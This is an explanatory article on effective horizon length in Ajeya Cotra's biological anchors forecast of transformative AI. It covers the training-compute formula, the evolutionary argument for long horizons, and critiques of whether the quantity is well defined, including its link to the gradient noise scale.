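# Criticisms of effective horizon length as a driver of AI training compute

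## What is effective horizon length, and how does it set the compute estimate?

Effective horizon length is an input to Ajeya Cotra's forecast of artificial intelligence in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It is roughly how much experience an AI system needs before one can tell whether a small change to the system helped. Cotra's estimate of the computation needed to train a very powerful system is proportional to this quantity. She thought horizons of half a minute and one year were both plausible, and training at the longer horizon would take about a million times as much computation.

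The "TAI" of the title is transformative AI, which Cotra defines as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster than today, so that output doubles in two and a half years instead of twenty-five. She asks when a developer could first afford the computation to train a single model that would have this effect once many copies of it were at work. Her central estimate was around 2050. This date is only a proxy for when the technology arrives, because data or suitable training environments might run short first. When she released the draft for comment in her post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that many of the inputs were not yet firmly established.

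### Why the estimate starts from the brain

Forecasters in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil estimated the computing power of the human brain, tracked the falling price of computation, and expected human-level AI at about the time when hardware with that much power became cheap. In the interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told Daniel Filan (2021) that such forecasts were too early because they underestimated the cost of finding the right program to run on the hardware. Open Philanthropy's separate study of the brain's computing power contains the same caution. A developer has to pay to train a system as well as to run it, and training requires running it many times. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games.

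Cotra estimated how much computation that search would take in six ways, which she called biological anchors. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation that one human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor starts from all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared. For the three neural network anchors, on which she relied most, she assumed an artificial network of roughly the brain's size and estimated how much data it would take to train with the methods of 2020. These three differ only in their assumption about effective horizon length, which is short, medium or long. The genome anchor uses the long-horizon method but assumes a network with far fewer adjustable numbers, about as many as there are bytes in the human genome.

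### The vocabulary of training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training consists of feeding the network data, scoring its output, and adjusting the parameters slightly to improve the score. The computation this takes is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. The most computation-intensive training run of 2019, for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, took about 10^23 FLOP.

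To compare a language model with a person, Cotra measures its data in subjective seconds, each the amount of data that corresponds to one second of human experience. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual summary of the framework by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, repeats her illustration: people read about three or four words a second, so three or four words of text make one subjective second for a language model. Because the unit measures data rather than elapsed time, a model could process several subjective years of text in a few hours. OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 3,000 subjective years of reading.

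Cotra's example of automating customer-service calls shows the stages of training. A company would start with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text from the internet. The company would then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower task with much less data. Here the model would learn to predict what human agents said in transcripts of recorded calls. The last stage would be reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The company would have the model handle calls, collect ratings of its service, and adjust the parameters to make the kind of response that earned high ratings more likely. One complete attempt at the task (here, one call) is an episode.

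### What the horizon measures

Cotra defines effective horizon length as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given confidence "whether a perturbation to the model improves performance or worsens performance" (quoted by the AI Futures Project in *Beyond The Last Horizon*). A perturbation is a small change to the model's parameters. Horizon length is measured in subjective seconds, and one horizon's worth of data counts as one sample, or data point.

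Next-word prediction is at the short end of the range. The model gets feedback on each predicted word immediately, so a sample is about one subjective second or less. If a model plays a ten-minute game of StarCraft and gets feedback only from the final result, the whole game, about 600 subjective seconds, yields one sample. Cotra gave Filan both of these examples and two with longer horizons: a student who works on a math problem for an hour before checking the answer, and an animal that lives for years before it either reproduces or fails to.

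Delay is the easiest cause of a long horizon to picture, but the definition includes others. Feedback may be rare, or it may be a noisy or biased proxy for what the developer wants. The results of an action may depend heavily on chance. Some inputs may be very important but rare, so a model must process a lot of data before a change in how it handles them affects its score. People disagree about whether one number can represent all of these factors.

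Two other quantities have similar names. The explicit horizon is the number of steps over which a training algorithm credits an action with later rewards. The developer chooses it, and it is only one of the things that affect effective horizon length. Time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a finished model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model trained with a short effective horizon length could still have a long time horizon.

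Explicit horizons did give Cotra a reason to make horizon length a separate input. She told Filan that the settings researchers used for Atari games in 2015 implied a horizon of about seven seconds, while those for the harder games Dota and StarCraft in 2020 implied five to ten minutes. She expected harder, more realistic tasks to have even longer horizons. If so, a forecaster who simply extrapolated from existing training runs would predictably assume too short a horizon.

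Most tasks combine skills with different horizons, and the H of the formula below is an average over them. Cotra illustrates this with an artificial case. An agent must learn to control a complicated body, a skill on which it gets feedback at every step, and must also learn to keep going left, which pays off only after 10,000 steps. If the first skill takes N samples and the second takes M, the effective horizon length of the whole might be

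(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

With 10,000 short samples for every long one, the average horizon is about 2 steps. The model still learns the long skill, but that skill is so simple that it adds little to the training compute. Something like this may have happened with OpenAI's Dota player, which beat humans at a game lasting about twenty minutes with a horizon of about two minutes. Its fast tactical play was so strong that it could win with mediocre overall strategy.

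The average can also change greatly with the share of samples given to short skills. In another of Cotra's sketches, a fraction q of the samples goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, with skills ranging from one subjective second to a billion. The effective horizon length is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2. Her figures can be reproduced by assuming that each skill length is ten times the one before. On that assumption, even in the 15-minute case, more than half of the average comes from the longest samples, which make up about one in two million.

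### The formula

For the neural network anchors, Cotra estimates the cost of training as a product:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates the amount of data a model needs to its size. K × P^α is therefore the number of samples the model needs. Multiplying this by H gives the subjective seconds of experience, and multiplying that by F gives the number of operations.

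The value of F is based on the human brain, which has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses (connections between nerve cells), each firing about once a second. If one firing is worth between one and ten operations, the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Cotra multiplies this by ten, which gives an F of about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She thought a transformative model might need somewhat less computation than a brain, but she gave more weight to the fact that designed things tend to be less efficient than their counterparts in nature (she compares cameras with eyes).

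Cotra derived P from F. In the networks of 2020, each parameter was typically used in 1 to 100 operations per run, and she estimated that a model working at human speed would run 0.1 to 10 times a second. A model with an F of 10^16 would therefore have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

The scaling law has a K of about 1,700 and an α of about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the samples. That exponent now looks too low, because later work on language models found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters, which puts α close to 1. In a comment under nostalgebraist's link post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton wrote that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than the models of the day would therefore need ten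 times more computation than Cotra had estimated. This change raises the compute estimate under all three neural network anchors but does not affect how H enters the calculation.

With Cotra's central values, P^α is about 3.8 × 10^11, and multiplying by K gives 6.5 × 10^14 samples, or about two per parameter. Training therefore takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP per subjective second of horizon, and H is the only value left to set.

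- At 32 seconds, the total is about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The model goes through some 660 million subjective years of experience.
- At 8.8 hours, which is a thousand times longer, it is about 2 × 10^35 FLOP.
- At one year, longer by another factor of a thousand, it is about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, and the experience comes to 650 trillion subjective years.

The number of samples is the same in all three cases, because Cotra assumes that a model's size determines how many times it needs feedback on its behaviour. H sets how much experience the model needs for each instance of feedback. The compute estimate is therefore proportional to H, so if the horizon is a thousand times too long, the estimate is a thousand times too high.

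Cotra applies the same formula to a much smaller problem, a model that learns to play an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She sets the horizon at one subjective hour, because people get good at a new game on roughly that timescale, and assumes a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 billion parameters and an F of 10^11. Training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at the prices she assumed. (Her written calculation has 10^11 where the parameter count should be, but the total is correct for 3 billion.) She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a demonstration with so little commercial value.

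### Three ranges of horizon length

Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" divided the possible values of H into three ranges. Within each, she used a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal multiples, so 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as 10 to 100. The arithmetic above uses the central value of each range.

| Anchor | Range of H, in subjective seconds | Central H | Product of central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) | Probability |
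|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 (17 minutes) | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 | 20% |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1 million (1.7 weeks) | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 1 million to 1 billion (32 years) | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 | 15% |

The text of the report puts the bottom of the long range at 8.8 hours, which must be a slip, since that is the midpoint of the medium range. Cotra writes that each range spans a factor of 1,000 and that the long range has a median of about one year, which fits a range starting at 1 million seconds but not one starting at 8.8 hours. Epoch AI also starts the long range at 1 million seconds.

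Her medians are lower than the products of the central values, by a factor of about 20 for the short anchor, 7 for the medium and 2 for the long. She combined whole probability distributions for F, H, K, P and α, and the median of such a combination need not equal the product of the separate medians. But Part 3 of the report, which presents these estimates, doesn't explain why the difference is so large or why the medians are lower rather than higher. The genome anchor has a similar gap of roughly a factor of ten. The gap may vary across the three neural network anchors only because of rounding. If the medium median of 3 × 10^34 is right and the others lie a thousand times below and above it, they would be 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37, each about midway between two powers of ten. Cotra rounds these to 10^31 and 10^38, while Epoch AI has 10^32 and 10^37. The discrepancy matters little when comparing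 one horizon with another, but anyone who reads the medians as exact will find the short and long anchors ten times further apart than their horizons warrant.

Summaries also disagree about the probabilities. Those in the table come from the list near the end of Part 3, where Cotra assigns a weight to each anchor. Epoch AI's summary reverses two of them, giving 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long. Cotra gives the three anchors that require the least compute a combined 35%. The lifetime anchor accounts for 5% of that and the genome anchor for 10%, so the short horizon must have 20%. The evolution anchor gets 10%, and the last 10% covers the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the anchors implies.

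The medium and long horizons, called the heavier anchors from here on, together carry 45% of the probability. The genome anchor also depends on a long horizon, since Cotra gives it an H of one to 32 years. More than half of her probability therefore rests on horizons longer than 17 minutes. She justified these horizons by arguing that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution may have needed whole lifetimes to select for that ability.

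For the neural network anchors, she called H "currently my biggest source of uncertainty" and considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She thought differing intuitions about how the short and long skills in a task average out were an important cause of disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

A year later Cotra told Filan that the brain's computing power was the most important input to get right, with horizon length second. This is more consistent with her earlier statement than it may seem. The brain estimate affects every anchor, directly or indirectly. In the neural network anchors, a larger F also means a larger P, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate changes training compute about sixtyfold, while a tenfold error in H changes it only tenfold. But she put the uncertainty about the brain at a couple of orders of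 magnitude, which becomes three or four in training compute, while her three ranges for H cover nine orders of magnitude.

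## Why might powerful AI need feedback over months or years?

Cotra's reason for expecting long horizons is an argument about how efficiently AI systems learn. It has four steps:

1. A transformative model must learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does.
2. The training algorithms that people write are much less efficient than this, and they are not improving fast enough to catch up soon.
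3. Training will therefore have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning. Researchers call this meta-learning.
4. Natural selection produced efficient learners over generations that lasted months or years. It may take about that much experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

The first step follows from how much a transformative model has to achieve. Cotra saw two ways a single model could speed up growth tenfold. It could take over a wide range of jobs, which would require learning each new job about as fast as a human recruit. Or it could speed up research on some other powerful technology by far more than tenfold. In that case, human scientists could not work fast enough to teach the model, so it would have to learn the field mostly by itself. Either way, she assumes the work involves a lot that the training data did not cover. If the data covered most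 jobs well, the model would need less ability to learn unfamiliar work.

For the second step, she compared the experience of the AI systems of 2020 with that of people.

| System | Subjective years of training | Approximate human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (StarCraft) | 400,000 | 10,000 |
| OpenAI Five (Dota) | 7,000 | 200 |
| GPT-3 (text) | 3,000 | 100 |

People usually reach professional level at StarCraft or Dota after a few years of training, while AlphaStar needed something like 100,000 times as much practice. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about almost every topic than any person has read, yet it was much less useful than people in nearly all language-based jobs.

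The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because a network has to learn from its training data things that people already know. Someone who takes up StarCraft can already see, plan and use a mouse, and Cotra notes elsewhere that babies may be born with expectations about faces, language and physical objects. But this head start leaves much of the gap of five orders of magnitude unexplained. Cotra suggests that people use reasoning and rules of thumb to work out how new information should change their thinking. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks, applies the same simple rule to every data point, and had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient with data.

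Her report was too pessimistic about algorithms in general. It assumed algorithmic progress of 30% a year, while Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts it at about 200%. But this figure concerns performance for a given amount of computation. A model could take much less computation to train and still need far more examples than a person.

In 2020 there was also little sign of the meta-learning the third step requires. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, but Cotra thought these were mostly tasks a person could do in under a minute from a description alone. She attributed this to models still being too small and their horizons too short.

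The fourth step is based on evolution. Bees, mice and crows learn things their ancestors never encountered, and dogs can learn over several months to guide the blind or find explosives. Cotra infers that, over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, motivation and development for efficient learning. The average generation probably lasted several months or years, so she uses that interval as a "naive" default for the horizon. She takes only the interval from evolution, not the amount of computation. Her separate evolution anchor assumes as much computation as natural selection used, and its median of 10^41 FLOP is about a thousand times that of the long-horizon anchor.

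The AI Futures Project makes the related point that humans have a head start on long tasks, because their ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years pursuing goals such as finding mates and avoiding predators. However, the genome limits how much of that experience people can inherit. It holds about 750 megabytes, and only some of that concerns the brain. Cotra took the genome's small size as a hint that there may be relatively little to learn over horizons of several years.

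### The imagined training run

Cotra found long-horizon training easiest to picture as scaled-up self-play, in which an AI system learns by playing against copies of itself. A developer would put many copies of an agent into rich simulated worlds, where they would compete and cooperate for reward over episodes of several subjective years. After each round, reinforcement learning or an evolutionary method would favour whatever earned the most reward over the whole episode.

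The idea is to recreate a pressure that may have made humans intelligent. Slightly cleverer people could win more allies and deceive more enemies, which made cleverness more useful for everyone else. Cotra cites a very small precedent, an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simple simulated world. Over many games, the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

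The horizon can be long without the competition, because its length depends on how long the model waits for feedback. For example, a model could spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and get feedback from a human judge only on the result.

This training could not happen at human speed. Cotra expected the model to run thousands of times a second, so that a few subjective years might pass in a few hours, with human interaction making up only a tiny part of the data. Even at 10,000 times human speed, a one-year episode takes 53 minutes, so one copy of the model could complete about 10,000 of them in a calendar year. The central long-horizon estimate is 650 trillion episodes, so finishing them in a year would require about 65 billion copies running at once.

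### How researchers might shorten the horizon

Cotra never treated this as the only route, and she gave several reasons why the horizon might be much shorter.

People can often judge an action before its results are in. Adults praise small children for brushing their teeth, so the children don't have to learn from the state of their teeth years later. Human overseers could similarly reward a model for steps they expect to lead to good results, or the model could imitate records of experts at work. Such feedback would be especially easy to provide if a small model could learn to predict human approval, because developers could then use the small model to score a much larger one as often as they liked.

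Long deliberation may also break down into short steps. A company's founder might decide to sell because the offer is good. The offer is good because the company isn't worth much, and it isn't worth much because the founder has no ideas for finding more users. A developer could train a model on steps of this size, chain many of them together to reach a complex decision, and then train the model to produce such decisions directly. DeepMind trained its game-playing program AlphaZero in essentially this way. The AI Futures Project describes human projects similarly, noting that Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years but worked on one stage at a time. On this view, a system needs more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks.

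Some skills might carry over from short cases to long ones. Cotra thought that a large enough model, trained on sums of increasing length, would probably learn the rules of arithmetic and so get much longer sums right too. She expected at least some such generalisation, since people can plan for outcomes more than a generation away. Other long tasks may be simple enough to learn from a few examples, as with the agent that only has to keep going left.

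Whether an AI needs such long feedback also depends on the task. A venture capitalist's work consists partly of separate investment decisions, and much of law, medicine and consulting involves understanding a new problem in hours or days. A model that did these parts well could be very valuable even if it could not maintain a professional relationship for years. When a model acts briefly but the consequences take a long time to appear, the developer can stop running the model and run only the simulated world. Cotra expected the world to take much less compute to run than the model.

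She based her probabilities on these possibilities. She thought that together they could plausibly shorten a horizon of several months by two or three orders of magnitude, which would put it in the medium range. Reaching the short range would take five or six, which she found less likely. So the medium-horizon anchor, to which she gave the most weight, rests largely on the same evolutionary argument as the long-horizon one, with a discount for these possibilities. If that argument fails, both anchors lose much of their support.

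Her list also includes many points that critics raised later. She accepted that human feedback might replace long-term outcomes, that chains of short reasoning steps might replace long episodes, and that short skills might generalise. Several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next could account for nearly all the training compute, and she gave the short-horizon anchor 20% partly for this reason. She disagrees with these critics about how likely such changes are and when they would happen. She thought it would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how to bring horizons down to a few minutes, and that this was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She also wrote that a more accurate model would treat short horizons as more likely over time.

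### Why would a generation set the interval?

The last step is the weakest. Natural selection takes a generation to act on a difference between two animals because it works only through survival and reproduction. Other methods need not take that long. A scientist can test which of two mice learns faster by putting both in a maze for an afternoon.

Cotra makes nearly the same point in discussing the evolution anchor. She writes that reproductive success is a very noisy signal, and that developers could plausibly build environments that test much more cleanly for the behaviour they want. A cleaner signal means a shorter effective horizon length by her own definition, but she doesn't give this as a reason for expecting shorter horizons. She also doesn't use generation lengths in her video-game example, where the horizon is only one hour.

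Natural selection also gets very little information from each life. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a survey of known results in population genetics, gives an upper limit of ½ ln(1 + SNR) nats per generation, where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise and a nat is about 1.4 bits. Even with a million times more signal than noise, the limit is only ten bits. Learning within a lifetime is much faster. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope estimates that a brain which updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and that each probably gathers more information than one round of selection. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* reports that the forecaster Marius Hobbhahn has argued for cutting the weight of the evolution anchor to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient.

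But gradient training has this advantage only when feedback is frequent. A model that reads for a subjective year makes about 100 million predictions and gets a correction for each one. If it instead spends the year writing a novel and then gets a mark out of ten, it receives at most 3.3 bits of information, which is no better than natural selection. Cotra's long horizon is meant for cases like the novel. The objection therefore works only if frequent feedback can teach a model to learn efficiently.

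Steven Byrnes comes closest to directly criticizing this step in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), although he was writing about the analogy in general. He considers an automated search that runs a learning algorithm until it understands the world, then edits the algorithm and starts again. He expects each run to take at least weeks or months of real time, so the search would collect perhaps dozens of bits of information. That is enough to tune a few settings in an algorithm that people have designed, but far too little to invent one. Byrnes concludes that engineers will invent the algorithm themselves, as they have with every major learning algorithm so far. In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to the code that engineers write, and training to a single lifetime. If that is right, training compute need not include the long evolutionary search.

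Byrnes's estimate of the information assumes a few slow runs, whereas the developer Cotra imagines has billions of fast copies and would collect plenty of bits. As a reply to Cotra, his argument is better read as one about compute. Byrnes points out that learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, which makes them well suited to human design but not to automated search. A developer who could write a good one would have no reason to use 10^38 FLOP searching for it.

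Commenters on the post raised two counterexamples. The first was a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Byrnes replied that the search had supplied at most 104 bits, on top of what he guessed were thousands of lines of human-written code. The second was GPT-3, which can read an article and then answer questions about it. Nobody designed that ability, so it supports the third step of Cotra's argument, that ordinary training can produce a learner. But it also counts against the fourth step, because GPT-3 learned the ability by predicting the next word and could take in only about 2,000 tokens at once, or eleven minutes of reading.

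One of these commenters thought the weak progress in meta-learning should raise the estimate for a fully automated approach only modestly, from 10^28 operations to perhaps 10^33, which is still below the median of the medium-horizon anchor. Jennifer Lin makes the opposite objection in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, arguing that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible architectures that both contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently by a computer. If so, even feedback over years might not be enough.

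A better argument for long horizons is based on human learning rather than evolution. Some skills a transformative model must acquire, such as doing original research in an unfamiliar field, take people months or years to learn. If early progress is a poor predictor of eventual performance, a developer may have to wait that long to see which model learns better. The horizon then depends on whether models that learn well over an hour also learn well over a year, which can't be inferred from generation lengths.

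## Is effective horizon length well defined?

Cotra treats effective horizon length (H) as a definite quantity, which a forecaster could in principle get right or wrong. Several readers of her draft doubted this. They asked what its units were, and whether it described a task, a model or a training method. The units are consistent, but the other doubts are harder to answer. Her definition leaves some choices open that can change H a hundredfold, and it gives no clear value for a model that learns most of its skills from one task and then uses them on another.

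### Units

One reader noticed that H seems to have three different units. It is defined as an amount of data, Cotra measures it in subjective seconds, and the formula for training compute requires subjective seconds per sample. The reader added that the step from data to seconds was an assumption.

Cotra resolves most of this in Part 3 of the report by giving units for each term of the formula. F is in FLOP per subjective second, H is in subjective seconds per effective horizon, and K × P^α is a number of effective horizons, so their product is in FLOP. Since a subjective second is an amount of data and one effective horizon of data is one sample, the three units agree. Similarly, a lap can be 400 metres long while a runner covers 400 metres per lap.

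The reader was right about the assumption. For a training run that has already happened, it makes no difference how many words count as one subjective second. Doubling the number doubles F and halves H, so the computation per sample stays the same. But Cotra takes F from the human brain rather than from a model, so a change in H is not offset by a change in F. For text, the possible error is small. She gives human speeds of about four words a second for reading, two and a half for speaking and slightly more than one for typing, so the choice of speed changes H by a factor of at most about four. Silent thought is harder to convert. At reading speed, an hour corresponds to more than 12,000 words, but a student who spends an hour on a maths problem may write down only a page. Even an error of that size is minor for a parameter that ranges over nine orders of magnitude.

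### Does it describe a task or a training run?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about what H is a property of. Kokotajlo was impressed by how much GPT-3 had learned despite its very short horizon length, and he thought humans have a horizon of about a second because the brain updates constantly. Shah replied that both remarks were type errors, because a horizon length belongs to a task and not to a model or a learning algorithm. GPT-3's tasks could have horizons as long as the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once, and its training text contained roughly 150 million stretches of that length. Shah therefore thought Cotra's framework was consistent with GPT-3 doing well at some tasks with horizons in the thousands of tokens.

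Kokotajlo replied by quoting the report's definition, which he took to mean the number of subjective seconds per sample during training. On that reading, it makes sense to speak of a model's horizon length, because every model's training run had some average number of subjective seconds per sample.

Cotra's wording fits both the reading that effective horizon length is a property of the task and the reading that it is a property of the model. She writes of the effective horizon length of "a transformative ML problem", which is a task. In a footnote, she describes GPT-3's horizon as short "on downstream tasks", meaning the tasks people give it after training, so here the horizon depends on both the model and the task. In a passage quoted in the forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, H is "the model's horizon length in subjective seconds".

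The two readings agree when a developer trains a model directly on the task it will perform. Suppose the task takes eight hours, feedback comes only at the end, and the model trains on a trillion samples of it. The task has a horizon of eight hours, and so does the average training sample. Now suppose the developer first trains the model on a trillion one-second samples of text and then on 10,000 samples of the eight-hour task. The task still has a horizon of eight hours, but the average sample now lasts about 1.0003 seconds. The two readings of H differ by a factor of nearly 29,000, and so do the compute estimates that follow from them.

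Shah conceded that the report's definition was consistent with Kokotajlo's reading. He said this was because Cotra imagined training a model on a single transformative task, where the choice of definition doesn't matter, and hardly discussed pretraining. The point about pretraining is a little unfair, since she does describe the view that learning to predict what comes next might account for almost all the training compute, but she never adjusts the definition to allow for it.

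Shah still thought the task-based concept was the useful one. Forecasters should expect AI to reach human level at summarising documents before it does as a personal assistant, even if both systems start from the same pretrained model. H is the only input to Cotra's formula that could account for the difference. Anyone who defines H by the training run needs another way to represent how hard the task is.

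This is a good reason to want a task-based quantity, but it doesn't make the formula correct for a pretrained model. With Cotra's values for K and α, the formula implies that the 150 million samples in Shah's example are enough to train a model with about 1.5 million parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, for which the formula requires about 10,000 times as many samples. Perhaps the long tasks GPT-3 can do are so simple that a tiny network could have learned them. If not, GPT-3 must have learned them mostly from predictions over shorter stretches of text, and the horizon of the task is a poor guide to how much compute the training took.

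Kokotajlo's reading has the opposite fault, because it makes the formula true by definition. If H is the average length of a sample in the training run, then H times the number of samples is the total amount of data, whatever the model learned. The formula cannot be used to forecast how much training compute a future system will need until someone knows what mixture of short and long samples that system requires.

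*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, suggests a compromise that treats the horizon as a property of a task but applies the formula separately to each phase of training. Pretraining would have a horizon of one token, and later training on human ratings would have a longer one. This removes the ambiguity, because the model trains directly on one kind of task within each phase. However, a forecaster then has several unknowns instead of one, including how many long samples a model needs after pretraining, and the formula was fitted to models that learned their task from scratch. The summary reports no test of the idea, but suggests that fairly simple experiments could test it.

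### How small a change, and how sure?

The reader who asked about units also wondered why the definition mentions perturbations. The formula uses the length of a sample, which seems different from a test of whether a small change improves a model.

In Cotra's StarCraft example, H is the length of one game. Epoch AI suggest that if a model has to judge whether a sentence is true, H might be the length of the sentence. But a single game or answer isn't enough to show which of two nearly equal versions of a model is better.

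Suppose one version succeeds at a task with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂. To tell them apart at 95% confidence, a developer has to run each version about this many times:

**1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Cotra's definition of effective horizon length (H) specifies only "a perturbation", without giving its size, but H depends on that size. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from 60% takes about 190 trials of each version of the model, while distinguishing 50% from 51% takes about 19,000. If each trial is a ten-minute game, that is 32 hours of play in the first case and about 130 days in the second. H is therefore about a hundred times longer for the smaller change, and it grows without limit as the change shrinks.

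The confidence level matters less. For the smaller difference, 80% confidence takes about 8,000 trials and 99% takes about 33,000. With that many trials, the test has only an even chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many.

The design of the test can matter more than either. If both versions attempt the same tasks, and the new version never fails where the old one succeeded, six tasks on which only the new version succeeds are enough for 95% confidence. With success rates of 50% and 51%, that takes about 600 trials rather than 19,000.

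Effective horizon length also depends on the kind of perturbation. Damage to a language model's grammar will show within a few sentences, but damage to its ability to keep track of a plot may take chapters to show. Cotra's definition averages over perturbations, but she doesn't specify how common each kind should be or the stage of training. Early in training, many changes to a model produce large improvements. Near the end, most of the remaining improvements are small, so they take more data to detect.

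Much of this would cancel out if forecasters used the same convention for every task. Cotra fitted K to tasks that researchers had already trained models on. If a stricter test made every H a hundred times larger, the fitted K would be a hundred times smaller and the compute estimate would not change, so only the ratio between the horizons of different tasks matters. If StarCraft and next-word prediction both take 19,000 samples to test, the ratio of their horizons is the ratio of their sample lengths, about 600 to 1. In practice, Cotra uses H this way.

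This defence works only if a sample of one task is about as informative as a sample of another. Suppose a certain gain in skill raises a StarCraft player's win rate from 50% to 60%. A comparable gain might raise a venture capitalist's success rate only from 10% to 11%, because so much depends on luck. By the formula above, detecting the second improvement takes about 7,200 investments, compared with 190 games for the first. The horizon of venture capital would then be nearly forty times longer than the delay alone implies. There is also no obvious way to decide which gains in the two jobs are comparable.

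### Is the formula true by definition?

A forecaster could avoid all these choices by defining H as whatever makes the formula correct. If a model of a given size needs 500 times as much data for a task as for next-word prediction, the task's H is 500 times as long. Jacob Hilton, who has measured how data needs grow in reinforcement learning, describes effective horizon length roughly this way, as a multiplier on the number of samples a model needs.

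This definition makes data needs proportional to H, so no experiment could show otherwise. H also doesn't explain why a task needs more data. The factor of 500 might come from delayed feedback, from luck, or from an agent that rarely stumbles on a good strategy, and H would be the same in each case. For a task on which nobody has trained a model, a forecaster can only get H by guessing how much data the task needs, which is what the formula was supposed to predict.

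Cotra's actual definition is not circular. She defines H as the amount of data needed to tell whether a perturbation to the model improves or worsens its performance. Separately, she says that at first sight she would expect training data to grow in proportion to H, which could be false. It would be true if training consisted of separate tests, each using H worth of data, and if the number of tests depended only on the size of the model. Natural selection works a little like this, but gradient descent makes many small, uncertain changes without first establishing that each one helps, and the errors tend to average out.

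The objection applies to how people use H rather than to its definition. Someone who picks a horizon because a job takes a year, and then multiplies by it, assumes that the perturbation test would take about a year and that data needs are proportional to the result. Researchers can check either assumption only if they set or measure the horizon independently of data needs. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* sets it independently by using tasks that have identical rules and differ only in how many actions they take to finish. Longer sequences alone made training severely unstable. This is evidence that length matters, though instability is different from a steady increase in the data a model needs.

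### The gradient noise scale

The closest thing to H that researchers regularly measure is the gradient noise scale. The gradient is the direction in which a training algorithm should adjust the parameters to improve the score fastest. The algorithm estimates it by averaging over a batch of samples, and each sample gives a slightly different answer. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define the simple version of the noise scale as

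**B = tr(Σ) / |G|²**

where G is the true gradient and tr(Σ) is the variance between samples, added up over all the parameters. In a batch of B samples, the noise in the estimate is about as large as the gradient itself. Well below that size, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress from each step. Well above it, more samples are mostly wasted.

This definition specifies what Cotra left open. The perturbation is the next training step, and the required confidence is the point where signal and noise are equal. Researchers can also measure the noise scale at any stage of training, and the result depends heavily on the stage. For a model trained to classify ImageNet photographs, McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale rose from 2,000 images to 100,000 during the main part of training, and to hundreds of thousands or millions near the end.

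The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude, across tasks where that batch ranged from 20 samples to more than 10 million. The smallest was for a simple image model and the largest was for the five-player version of Dota, where the team could establish only a lower bound. They also expected the noise scale to be larger when rewards are rare or time horizons are long, so it seems very similar to H.

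The noise scale measures how much data is useful for one training step, while effective horizon length (H) is supposed to determine the data needed for all of training. In the theory behind the noise scale, the least data that can train a model equals the largest useful batch multiplied by the smallest possible number of steps. Data needs would be proportional to the noise scale if every task took the same minimum number of steps for a model of a given size. Cotra's formula requires something like this, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

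Filan raised the similarity with Cotra in 2021. She replied that the two ideas were related but different. In her first example, a model classifies photographs but finds out whether it was right only 1% of the time. The feedback is much noisier, but she would still count this as a horizon of one step because the model can process all the photographs in parallel. In her second example, a model has to walk to a kitchen, boil coffee and pour it into a cup before it gets a perfectly accurate score. The feedback is less noisy, but the horizon is longer because the steps must happen one after another.

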